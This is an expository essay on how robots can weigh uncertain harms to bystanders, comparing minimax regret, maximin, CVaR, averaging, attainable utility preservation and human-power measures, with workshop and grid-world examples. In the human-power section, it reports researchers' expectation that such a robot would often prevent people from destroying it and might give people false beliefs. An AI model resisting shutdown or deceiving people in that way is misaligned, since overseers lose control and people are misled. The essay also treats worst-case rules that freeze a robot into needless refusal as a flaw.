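Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, describe regret as the gap in performance between the best strategy chosen after the true rewards are known and the strategy chosen before. If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ and the true rewards are in the set, no other policy would have done better by more than δ on average. So δ limits how much the agent can lose by not knowing the true rewards. Maximin instead guarantees a minimum score, and neither guarantee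 depends on assigning probabilities to the models.

The regret guarantee also limits harm, though less tightly than maximin does. Let R, H and λ again stand for task reward, harm and penalty weight, and suppose that doing nothing is possible and harmless under every model. The best achievable score is then at least 0, so R − λH ≥ −δ, which gives H ≤ (R + δ)/λ. Since δ can't exceed the maximum regret of doing nothing, which is at most the largest available task reward, the harm is at most twice that reward divided by λ. This is double the maximin limit. If the largest reward is 10 points and λ is 1, the limit is 20 points instead of 10.

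In return for the looser limit, the robot does more work. Suppose it can do nothing or do a job worth R, which causes either no harm or an amount h. With a weight of 1, doing nothing has a maximum regret of R, and doing the job has a maximum regret of h − R if h is larger than R. Minimax regret therefore favours the job if h is below 2R, while maximin favours it only if h is below R. An agent that averages over the two outcomes and puts the chance of harm at one half has the same 2R threshold as minimax regret.

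In this simple case, minimizing the largest regret amounts to treating the harm as if it had a 50% chance of happening. That seems reasonable for a stranger the robot knows nothing about. It is too cautious if the chance is one in a million, and a large enough harm will still stop the robot. The rule keeps maximin's protection against rare disasters. The cleaning robot from the earlier example still refuses its shortcut, because the long way round has a regret of at most 1 and the shortcut's could be 4,999.

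### Whose loss counts

So far, regret has covered the whole objective, task reward and harm together. A designer who worries about bystanders might prefer to minimise regret over their welfare alone. Under each model, this regret is the harm the policy does minus the least harm any policy could do.

| Action | Harm under M1 | Harm under M2 | Harm under M3 | Largest regret over the bystander's welfare |
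|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the key | 0 | 20 | 9 | 20 |
| B: return the key | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| C: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the workshop, doing nothing harms nobody, so the least possible harm is always 0 and the bystander's regret equals the harm. Minimising that regret keeps the robot out again, and so does using it as a penalty. Subtracting the largest regret over the bystander's welfare from the task rewards of 10, 8 and 0 gives −10, −1 and 0, which are the maximin scores. The scores match whenever the agent knows the task reward of each policy and one option is harmless under every model. A regret penalty on bystanders' welfare alone is then equivalent to the worst-case rule, and the main argument for regret, that doing nothing has a downside, no longer applies.

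The two do differ when inaction can hurt somebody. If a person is waiting for the robot to unlock the workshop and loses 15 when it stays away, the best policy for that person is to unlock the door. Doing nothing has a regret of 15 over their welfare, but a penalty with inaction as its baseline would count no harm.

A different approach protects the other agent with a commitment and measures regret only in the acting agent's own reward. In *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017) consider an agent that commits, for example, to freeing up a tool by a certain time so that another agent can plan around it. The agent must keep the commitment with at least a stated probability in every environment it considers possible. Among the policies that do so, it chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret, measured only against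 other policies that keep the commitment. If the workshop robot commits to having the key on its hook, the commitment rules out keeping the key, and returning it is the best remaining choice.

The guarantee holds for any penalty weight, which helps when nobody knows how to set the weight. But it covers only the harm that the designer thought of, so it doesn't protect the person who is disturbed by any entry. It is also made at the start and may not hold later. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent commits to reaching a state with a probability of at least 0.8, but bad luck can leave it somewhere from which no plan achieves that probability.

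### Finding the policy

With a few actions and a few models, a table of regrets is enough. For larger problems, Regan and Boutilier set up a contest between a planner and an imaginary adversary:

1. The planner solves a linear program, the master problem, to find the policy f with the smallest δ such that r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every pair of rewards r and rival policy g found so far.
2. The adversary looks for the rewards and rival policy that give f the largest regret.
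3. If that regret is larger than δ, the new pair becomes another constraint and the planner tries again. If not, f is the minimax-regret policy.

In the workshop, suppose the planner starts with only M1, under which nobody comes. It keeps the key, with a regret of 0. The adversary then adds M2, under which someone needs the key, and compares the planner's policy with returning the key, which gives the planner a regret of 16. The planner may randomise, so it minimises its largest expected regret under the two models by keeping the key with probability 1/9 and returning it with probability 8/9. The expected regret is then 16/9 under either model. M3 also gives 16/9, so the adversary cannot raise the regret further and the procedure stops.

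The adversary's step takes the most computation because it has to choose the rewards and the rival policy together, and its objective multiplies one by the other. Regan and Boutilier use a mixed integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every pair of a state and an action. They found that exact computation was practical only for small MDPs. Letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values made it much faster, with an average error well under 10%. But this shortcut can understate the largest regret, so δ is no longer a guarantee unless someone checks the final policy exactly. Under maximin, the adversary chooses only the rewards, and the whole problem needs just a pair of linear programs.

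The largest regret is also easy to minimise when the list of bystander goals is short and the world responds to the agent in the same way in every model. The planner can first find the best score under each goal and then solve one linear program. The problem becomes harder when the set of goals is too large to list. If an MDP has 50 reward parameters and each is known only to lie between two bounds, the worst case is at one of the set's 2⁵⁰ (more than a million billion) corners.

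Xu and Mannor showed that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain, according to *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012). One way to reduce the computation is to consider only nondominated policies, which are those that are best for some rewards in the set. The adversary never needs to choose a rival policy from outside this group, and the planner can build its own policy as a random mixture of policies within it. Oh and Kim's algorithm lists nondominated policies orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method, but there can be very many of them.

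### Why the calculation doesn't split into steps

Regan and Boutilier rule out the usual step-by-step calculation because it would let the adversary choose new rewards at every step. In the example with two doors, moving the furniture scores 2 whichever door the person wants, so its true regret is 0, while refusing has a regret of 2. If the goal can change at each step, the harm could be anything from 0 to 10, so moving the furniture appears to have a maximum regret of 3, and refusing a maximum regret of 7. The robot still makes the right choice, which it didn't under maximin, but it can guarantee only that its regret is at most 3, when the true figure is 0. With three doors, the apparent regrets are 8 for moving the furniture and 7 for refusing, so the robot wrongly refuses.

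Regret has a further difficulty that maximin lacks. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, show that regret does add up step by step if there is only one model:

regret(s) = Σ over a of π(s, a) × [ gap(s, a) + Σ over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × regret(s′) ]

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The gap is the amount by which the action would raise the total cost if the agent acted optimally from then on. To calculate it, the agent needs the optimal cost from the next state, which depends on all the model's predictions about later steps. If the adversary switches models along the way, the standard of comparison changes too.

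Rigter and colleagues originally stated that a step-by-step method is exact under rectangularity, when the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest. In the thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), Rigter acknowledges an error in this result but says that the original paper's experiments and its results for linked uncertainties stand. Engelen and colleagues have since proved that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard even with independent uncertainties, and that even checking the largest regret of a given policy is hard. Rectangularity does make maximin tractable, and Grand-Clément explains that only rectangular sets allow a step-by-step equation whatever the rewards are.

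Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove a related result for deterministic policies and a finite list of models. They turn 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a set, into a planning problem. Each state stands for a variable, the agent's action there sets it to true or false, and each model gives a reward of 1 if the assignment satisfies one particular clause. Any single clause can be satisfied, so the best achievable score under each model is 1. A policy with no regret therefore exists only if one assignment satisfies all the clauses.

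In this proof, the best score is the same under every model, so minimizing the largest regret is the same problem as maximizing the lowest score. Maximin is therefore just as hard here, and the proof doesn't count against regret in particular. The result of Engelen and colleagues is better evidence that regret takes more computation than maximin.

In practice, the difficulty depends heavily on the problem. The exact algorithm of Lutz and colleagues took 9 seconds to find the best single policy for a maintenance problem with 501 states and 18 models and prove it optimal. On a grid world with 49 states and five models, it reached its five-minute limit without proving its answer optimal.

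Rigter and colleagues offer an approximation for linked uncertainties, in which the adversary may change the model only every *n* steps. The regret it calculates is never below the true regret, and raising *n* from one to two or three can't increase it. They tested the method on 250 random medical problems, each with 15 possible models of how a patient's health would respond to three treatments. They measured each policy's largest regret as a share of the worst result from any method. The one-step version averaged 0.596 and took 5 seconds. The three-step version took 78 seconds and averaged 0.497, the lowest of all the methods.

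The policies were then tested on 100 models that the planner had not seen. The three-step version averaged 0.625, up from 0.497, and a different method did best with 0.574. Because the worst method sets the scale in each test, the rise doesn't measure how much protection the policy lost. The change in ranking does suggest that part of its lead was specific to the 15 models it had planned for. These results don't show whether regret is the right thing to minimise, since a method designed to minimise regret has an obvious advantage when regret is the score.

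### Knowing only what matters to the choice

If two bystander models lead to the same best policy, the agent gains nothing by telling them apart. Uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice of policy adds nothing to regret. Regan and Boutilier use this idea to decide what to ask a user. They ask whether the reward for a certain action in a certain state is at least some amount, and the answer halves the range of possible values. They got the best results by asking about rewards with wide ranges in states that the current policy or its strongest rival would often visit.

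They tested it on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, five actions and therefore 50 reward parameters. On average, the maximum regret fell to zero in fewer than 100 questions, so the agent had a provably optimal policy even though 67.8% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total length of the ranges, remained. Asking about whichever range was widest cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. The regret-based method soon overtook maximin even on the guaranteed minimum score, which maximin is designed to maximise, because its questions were more informative.

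A second test divided computing resources between two servers whose demand changes over time, a problem with 900 state-action pairs. The regret-based method used questions about 12% of the pairs and brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions. The equivalent maximin method used questions about 68%. In both tests, the answers came from simulated users who were always right. A real bystander may be absent or may never have agreed to answer questions, so these results apply more directly to an agent that asks its own user, for instance about which side effects matter.

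An agent that can find out who is present before it acts may not need to settle on one policy. Lutz and colleagues study how much it helps to prepare a few policies in advance and pick one when the true model becomes known. In all of their benchmarks, the largest drop in regret came from preparing two policies instead of one, and in two benchmarks the second policy removed regret completely. The workshop robot could likewise prepare one policy that keeps the key and another that returns it. One of the two is best under each of the three models, so the robot has no regret as long as it can look round before starting.

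An agent usually can't observe what bystanders mind, since a look through the door shows only whether somebody is there. Engelen and colleagues let an agent choose among its prepared policies by trying them out. In a simulated data centre, regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two, assuming the agent always picked the better one. With ten policies, the agent had identified the best one in only about half of the runs after 10,000 trials, although the policy it had settled on was by then nearly as good. In a shared building, people would have to live through those trials.

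### Bystanders who rarely appear in training

Regret can also guide the choice of training situations for an agent. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal there. In their example, a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that learns to go to the cheese.

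Training on average reward provably allows the wrong goal if the situations that distinguish the two goals are rare enough. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If the cheese is elsewhere in 0.5% of the mazes and training stops within 0.01 of the best average reward, the mouse can ignore the cheese and still meet that threshold. In regret-based training, an adversary picks the mazes where the mouse's reward falls furthest short of the best possible. A policy within 0.01 of the smallest maximum regret is then within 0.01 of the best average reward on any mix of those mazes it meets later.

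In grid-world experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. They also showed that training on the worst-case reward can fail when some situations offer little reward to any policy, because an adversary that looks for low scores can keep choosing those situations.

A robot trained mostly in empty buildings might learn to ignore bystanders in the same way, and regret-based training could help by putting people in its path more often. But the proof assumes a reliable reward for the true goal, even in rare situations. The main result also assumes the agent can see which situation it is in, so it can respond to each one separately and have no regret. A robot that doesn't know what a stranger wants can't fit its response to the stranger's goal, so it may have regret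 whatever it does. The paper is good evidence for using regret to choose training situations, but only weak evidence for using it to choose between guesses about a stranger's goals.

### Options that the agent never takes

Regret compares each policy with the best one available, so a new option can change the agent's choice without being chosen itself. This is the main objection to the rule. Suppose that the workshop robot could also soundproof the room (action D). The work costs 30 points and is worth 50 to the person whom any entry disturbs. If the robot gets credit for help as well as a penalty for harm, D scores −30, −30 and 20 under the three models. The best achievable score under M3 rises from 1 to 20, and the regrets become:

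| Action | Regret under M1 | Regret under M2 | Regret under M3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the key | 0 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| B: return the key | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| C: do nothing | 10 | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| D: soundproof the room | 40 | 36 | 0 | 40 |

The robot used to return the key and now keeps it, even though nothing about the key has changed and the robot doesn't soundproof anything. A person who needs the key now loses 20 instead of 2. This can't happen under maximin or averaging, because an action's score under those rules doesn't depend on which other actions are available.

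Defenders of minimax regret can reply that D is relevant, because if the robot could have scored 20 under M3, returning the key does fall 21 points short. They can add that most extra options have no effect. An option matters only if it raises the best achievable score under some model, so nobody can manipulate the robot by adding options that are worse than an existing one under every model. When Rigter and colleagues remove unpromising actions to save time, they keep every action that belongs to the best policy they computed for some model, so the comparison doesn't change. These replies show that the effect is limited, but they don't explain why somebody should lose a key because soundproofing is possible.

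The problem also arises when the penalty counts only harm. Giving no credit for help would remove this particular example, since D would then score −30 or less under every model. But an option with a task reward of 20 that harms only the person who needs the key, by 50 points, would score 20, −30 and 20. With that option available, the largest regrets for the original three actions are again 19, 21 and 20, and the robot again keeps the key.

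The commitments of Zhang and colleagues are a better answer. If the robot has promised to leave the key on its hook and measures regret only in its own task reward, it returns the key whether or not either new option is available. The designer then has to decide which promises the robot should make, and so takes on part of the judgement that was left to the regret rule.

Another possible reply is to randomise. In the original workshop, keeping the key with probability 1/9 and returning it with probability 8/9 cuts the largest expected regret from 2 to 16/9. Zhang and colleagues show that in some problems every minimax-regret policy has to randomise, even if the environment involves no chance. But for a person who needs the key, randomising doubles the expected loss from 2 to 4, and one time in nine they lose 20. Even with randomising, the choice still depends on what other options are available.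 With soundproofing available, the best mixture keeps the key about 15% of the time, returns it 53% of the time and soundproofs the room 32% of the time. This reduces the largest expected regret from 19 to about 13.9, but the robot now gives up 30 points to soundproof the room in nearly a third of cases, even though there may be nobody who benefits.

The same dependence can make an agent change its plans when it has learned nothing about the people around it. Suppose the robot decides to keep the key while soundproofing is still possible, and then the materials run out. If it now compares only the remaining actions, returning the key is best again. It can avoid the reversal by still counting the lost option, but then its behaviour depends on something it can no longer do. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) specifies the menu of options used to calculate each regret, and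 proves that a condition for consistent choices over time requires the agent's set of beliefs to be rectangular. Beliefs about a person who wants the same door all day don't meet that requirement, so an agent that shares a building with such a person can't count on this kind of consistency.

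## The case for averaging over bystanders, with extra weight on bad outcomes

Maximin and minimax regret let one or two bystander models determine the robot's choice, however unlikely those models are. A robot that averages over the models can use whatever it knows about how likely each one is.

Evidence can gradually change the averaging robot's behaviour. Suppose the workshop robot has done its job 200 times and nobody has minded. After each visit, the averaging robot gives less probability to the model in which any entry disturbs someone. The maximin robot's behaviour does not change until somebody removes that model from its list, and then it enters immediately. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives two examples of what too much attention to unlikely outcomes can cause: a robot avoids a patch of red floor because it could conceivably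 be lava, and a car never merges onto a busy highway.

Averages also take little computation. If the bystander models differ only in what people want, a policy's average score equals its score under the average reward. The robot can therefore average the rewards first and solve one ordinary MDP, however many models there are. This works in the door example, where choosing the worst goal separately at each step doubled the harm from 5 to 10. If the person is equally likely to want either door, blocking each one does 2.5 points of expected harm, which gives the correct total of 5. The total is still 5 with more doors. Averaging the rewards first no longer gives the best plan if the models also disagree about how people move or react, or if the robot can learn what people want along the way.

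### Protecting goals that nobody listed

A broad average may also protect people whose goals are missing from the list, because many goals depend on the same things. For example, someone who wants to cook and someone who wants to make tea both need a usable kitchen.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) relies on this overlap. The designer picks n auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary stand-ins for goals that might matter. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the penalised reward for taking action a in state s as:

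R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

R is the task reward, λ is the penalty weight and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward of kind i that the agent could collect by taking action a now and then pursuing that reward as well as possible. The penalty grows with the average change in what the agent could achieve, and both gains and losses increase it.

The penalty is small for anything the agent can easily undo. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, then for any reward between 0 and 1, the best total it can achieve differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.97, this limit is 1 point for a change the agent can reverse in one step, while an irreversible change could lower the total by up to 33 points.

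The first tests of AUP used grid worlds with a few dozen states and many random auxiliary rewards. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. It gets no reward for green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs them.

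The agent had only one auxiliary reward. It moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which became the reward. The network's training included no information that green cells mattered. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximise the number, and the last 3.9 million learning its task while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. A comparison agent trained for five million steps with no penalty.

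| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Build patterns, few green cells nearby | higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells nearby | lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

An agent with a cruder penalty on every difference from the starting state did better on side effects in the last two tasks but earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, it usually wandered and earned nothing.

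Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the achievable total for a wide range of rewards, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. The results only partly support this. A cruder random reward, made without the compression network, nearly halved side effects in the first task but achieved little in the other three. The agent did worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one, although averaging over more rewards should protect more, as it had in the small grid worlds. The agents also played the levels they had trained on. Averaging did not prevent paralysis either, since the agent stopped moving when the final penalty weight was far enough above 0.5.

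### When the true objective comes later

AUP began as a practical recipe, and *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) later gave it a clearer rationale. In the paper's model, an agent starts with only a probability distribution over possible objectives. At some unknown time its designer reveals the true one, and the agent pursues it from then on. The paper proves that the best behaviour before the reveal balances reward under the average objective with the agent's average ability to pursue whichever objective turns out to be true.

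If the designer has the same probability p of revealing the objective at each step, the agent can find this behaviour by solving an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) × (average of R(s)) + p × (average of V*(s))

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Both averages run over the possible objectives R, and V*(s) is the best achievable total under each. A designer who expects to step in after about 100 steps would set p to 0.01. The problem in its original form belongs to a class that is very hard to solve in general, so this is a large saving.

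They tested AUP by this standard in two small grid worlds, revealing the objective after ten steps. In one, an agent in a hurry pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it out. Over 1,000 random objectives, the AUP agent did better than an ordinary agent on 78%, with a median advantage of 10.27 points. In the other, the side effect is bumping into a person who is pacing up and down. There the AUP agent did better on only 49%, with a median difference of −0.03.

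However, the AUP agent was 495 points ahead on an objective that explicitly penalised the bump. Turner and colleagues say they are unsure why the two grid worlds differ. The reason may be that bumping into somebody does little to limit what the agent can do afterwards, so it hardly affects how well the agent can do on a random objective.

AUP's main weakness as protection for bystanders is that it protects the agent's own options rather than theirs. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points this out, and Yang and colleagues draw the same distinction. Protecting the agent's options makes sense if the designer will give the agent a new objective, because the designer then needs the agent's abilities. But a bystander has to act for themselves. In the workshop, a robot that can take the key off its hook at any time can do almost the same things if it keeps the key. AUP therefore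 barely penalizes it for keeping the key, even though the person who needs the key loses 20.

Yang and colleagues add that counting the places a bystander can still reach would also miss some harm. A place may stay reachable only because somebody else takes the bystander there, so the bystander's own actions no longer make any difference.

The averaging is easy to reuse for other purposes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies it to an agent that has to accept being switched off, and the average can cover, among other things, whether the off switch still works. To protect bystanders, the designer has to replace the agent's value functions in the formula with the bystanders', as the averaged reward of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues does. The designer then again has to work out what the bystanders might want and how likely each possibility is.

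### Averaging over the worst few per cent

Even with the right value functions, an agent that averages will accept the risk of a terrible outcome for somebody if that outcome is unlikely enough. A middle course is to use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst fraction f of probability. To calculate it for a policy, the agent lists the policy's scores under each bystander model from lowest to highest, adds up the models' probabilities from the bottom until they reach f, and averages the scores over that part of the probability.

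The workshop robot gives its three models probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If it keeps the key, the scores in the worst 10% of probability are −10 and 1, which average −4.5. If it returns the key, they are −1 and 6, which average 2.5.

| Action | All the probability | Worst 10% | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the key | **8.55** | −4.5 | −10 |
| B: return the key | 7.45 | **2.5** | −1 |
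| C: do nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The robot keeps the key if it averages over everything, returns it if it averages over the worst 10%, and stays out if it averages over the worst 5%. Here the worst 5% is a single model, so CVaR is the same as maximin. If the robot has to pick one of the three actions, it returns the key for any f between about 6% and 45%, so the choice of f doesn't have to be precise.

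CVaR also offers some protection against wrong probabilities. It equals the lowest average possible from shifting probability between the models without raising any model above 1/f times its original probability. When f is 10%, the robot in effect allows for each bad model being up to ten times as likely as it estimates.

CVaR also stops the cleaning robot from taking the shortcut it took under plain averaging. Over the worst 10% of probability, the one in 10,000 chance of ruining somebody's work averages 5 points of harm instead of 0.5, and the shortcut earns 1. The robot would go the long way round if it estimated the chance at anything above one in 50,000.

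The limit on harm is also between those of maximin and plain averaging. Let R again be the policy's task reward, and suppose that doing nothing is possible and harmless. A bystander whose model has a probability of at least f can then suffer at most R/λ, as under maximin. If the model's probability p is smaller than f, the limit is f/p times as high. For example, if f is 10% and p is one in 10,000, the limit is 1,000 times the maximin limit, compared with 10,000 times for plain averaging. The protection against the rarest disasters is therefore still weak.

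CVaR is fairly easy to compute as well, because it has a second definition:

CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (1/f) × average of max(σ − score, 0) ]

If returning the key has an f of 10%, setting σ = 6 gives 6 − 10 × 0.05 × 7 = 2.5, as before. When only the rewards are uncertain, Brown and colleagues use this form to find the best policy with a single linear program, without assuming rectangularity. They solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. A similar measure, value at risk, uses only the score at the cut-off point, so it ignores how bad the scores get beyond that point. Finding the best policy under value at risk is also NP-hard.

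### Cautious robots that learn from demonstrations

The experiments of Brown and colleagues concern robots that learn from demonstrations and are unsure what the demonstrator wanted. There are no bystanders in them. The robot maximises a mixture of the average and CVaR:

w × average + (1 − w) × CVaR

It averages when w = 1 and uses only the worst part of the distribution when w = 0. In the workshop, even the strict 5% version would get the robot back to work if the average had a little weight. When choosing among the three actions, the robot returns the key for any w between about 0.12 and 0.89.

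In one test, a factory must decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Leaving them alone is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, and more so as the machine gets older. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 possible sets of costs and calculated CVaR over the worst 1%. The policy optimized only for the average never replaced anything. The policy optimized only for CVaR sometimes replaced parts in the two middle stages of the machine's life and always did in the last. Policies optimized for a mix of the two performed slightly worse on average but much better in the bad cases.

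Another test used a grid of white and red cells. The robot saw one demonstration of someone avoiding the red cells on the way to the exit, but then had to start from a corner the demonstrator never visited. When it averaged over 2,000 guesses about the penalties, it took a shortcut through the red cells. An older method that plans for the worst case avoided the red cells, but it copied the demonstrator so closely that it didn't always reach the exit quickly.

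When the robot used only CVaR over the worst 5%, it still crossed one red cell, because under some guesses the white cells were penalized too and a long detour would be worse. It avoided red completely only when Brown and colleagues measured its score relative to the demonstrator's. A designer can't rely on caution about the total score to make the robot leave something alone, since a long detour might also be heavily penalized.

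Both CVaR versions did better than the older methods, but Brown and colleagues tested them on the same distribution of guesses that the robot had planned with, so the results show that the method works as intended when the probabilities are right. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movement and to environments whose workings the robot doesn't know in advance. It reports significant gains over other methods when few demonstrations leave the reward very uncertain.

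### Counting what people are able to do

CVaR still needs scores for each bystander in common units, which real people don't supply. Heitzig and Potham, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and again in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), avoid the problem by measuring what people are able to achieve. Their robot has no task of its own and never guesses what anybody currently wants. It tries to increase human power, which the 2026 version builds up in four stages:

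- goal-attainment capability: C = 1 if the person has attained the goal, and otherwise γ × the expected C one step later
- individual power: I = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all the person's possible goals
- aggregate power: P = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people
- long-term power: L = −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ

C is the probability that a person attains a given goal, discounted for delay. It lies between 0 and 1, so nobody counts for more by wanting something more intensely. Individual power is measured in bits. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits, and if the robot takes the key needed for two of them, they have 1 bit left.

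The exponent ζ is above 1, so reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Two outcomes that the person can attain with certainty are then worth 1 bit, while four outcomes with a 50% chance each are worth 0 bits.

The parameter ξ sets how much inequality between people matters. Suppose two people have 4 bits of power between them and ξ is 1. If they have 2 each, P is 1, and if one has 3 and the other has 1, P is about 0.68. When ξ is close to 0, the robot ranks situations almost entirely by total power. When ξ is very large, only the person with the least power matters, which is maximin over people.

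The parameter ρ does the same for uncertainty about how events will turn out. For example, suppose that at a single moment, with η = 1, aggregate power is equally likely to be 0 or 4 bits, an average of 2. The robot treats this gamble as worth a certain 0.91 bits when ρ = 1 and 0.33 bits when ρ = 3. The remaining parameter, η, discourages sacrificing people's power at one time for more at another.

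A corollary in the 2026 version shows how far this protects an individual. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, they lose their last choice between two things. No gain to k other people who had 1 bit each can make up for this loss, provided that k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. Before the loss, the k + 1 people together added (k + 1)/2^ξ to the sum in P, which is at most 1. Afterwards, the person with no choice left adds 1 alone, so the sum grows however much power the others gain.

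With ξ = 1, the value chosen in 2025, this protects someone against gains to one other person. Protecting them against gains to 1,000 others requires a ξ of about 10, and against gains to a million others, about 20. The designer therefore has to know roughly how many people the robot's actions could benefit. Heitzig and Potham accept that so much aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

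They also work out when such a robot would ask for confirmation. A person wants it to do either A or B but makes a mistake in 10% of orders and confirmations. If any confirmation doesn't match the order, the two start again. The person discounts each step by a factor of 0.99. By the 2026 formula, the person's capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the robot asks once. The 2025 formula gave two confirmations for the same numbers because it didn't count the delay in the final, successful round. With either formula the robot eventually obeys, since otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal at all.

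### Why people expect the worst of the robot

The 2025 version also contains a worst case, in the robot's model of how people plan. The robot assumes that people plan for the most harmful thing it might do, among the actions it hasn't promised to avoid. This assumption, which Heitzig and Potham say is "not for realism", is meant to give the robot a reason to make promises. Each promise removes some of the robot's possible actions, which can improve the worst case but never make it worse, whereas an average could go down if the robot ruled out something helpful.

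In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants either A or B and has two buttons, and the robot can label the buttons, leave them blank or do one of the tasks itself. If the buttons are blank, either one might bring the wrong result, so the robot expects the person to press one at random. With ζ = 2 and a robot that reacts differently to each button, the person then has −1 bit of power. If the robot does A itself, the person has 0 bits. Labelled buttons give up to 1 bit, and labelling is the best choice as long as the person presses the right button more than about 71% of the time. Heitzig and Potham note that averaging over the robot's possible actions would give the same result, so the example doesn't show that using the worst case is necessary.

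In a small grid-world test of the 2025 version, a locked door stood between a person and most of the grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test included only one person, so it didn't cover conflicts between people.

Human power is also an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot would usually let people pause it but would often stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that made them coordinate better. The soft maximisation in the 2025 title is a partial safeguard. The robot favours actions that score well but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure has missed something.

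### Where the probabilities come from

The obvious objection to all these methods is that they need probabilities or a model of how people behave, and for strangers there may be no good source of either. Brown and colleagues' method needs a distribution over rewards, and they say it doesn't guarantee safety. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli admit that uncertainty about the objective is itself hard to specify. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour.

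The difficulty remains even if the measure leaves out what people actually want, because the result depends on how the designer divides up the possible goals. Suppose a person in an office can reach a kitchen and eight desks. If the list of goals has one entry for the kitchen and one for "a desk", the person loses 1 bit when the kitchen is blocked. If each desk has its own entry, the person loses only 0.17 bits, though nothing about the kitchen has changed. Heitzig and Potham discuss this problem and suggest making every state of the world a possible goal. The designer then no longer chooses the goals, but the result depends on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states.

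Supporters of averaging can reply that choosing which models count as plausible also requires judgements about likelihood. These judgements are cruder, because each model is either excluded entirely or included in a set where it may determine the robot's choice by itself. With averaging, a mistake about an unlikely model would have little effect on the choice unless the harm was very large or the choice was already close.

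Defenders of averaging can add that the probabilities assigned to people's goals can change. Heitzig and Potham suggest a version that starts by weighting all goals equally and gives some more weight as the robot learns what people want. How quickly it learns and forgets determines whether it behaves more like a general protector of options or more like a personal assistant. But the robot can learn little about a bystander who passes through once, so the starting weights would almost entirely determine how it weighs that person's goals.

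CVaR is probably the best reply where the probability estimates are rough but not wildly wrong. At the 10% level, it allows for the robot underestimating a bad model's probability by up to a factor of ten. That margin is far too small if the robot puts the chance of ruining somebody's work at one in a million and the truth is one in 1,000. Nor does the margin help if the robot has never thought of the person at all, because multiplying a probability of zero by ten still gives zero.

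## The case for asking before changing anything uncertain

Averaging, maximin and minimax regret are ways of acting on guesses about bystanders, but a robot that can ask may not have to guess. On this view, the robot at first leaves alone anything that somebody might mind it changing, and each answer can free it to do more.

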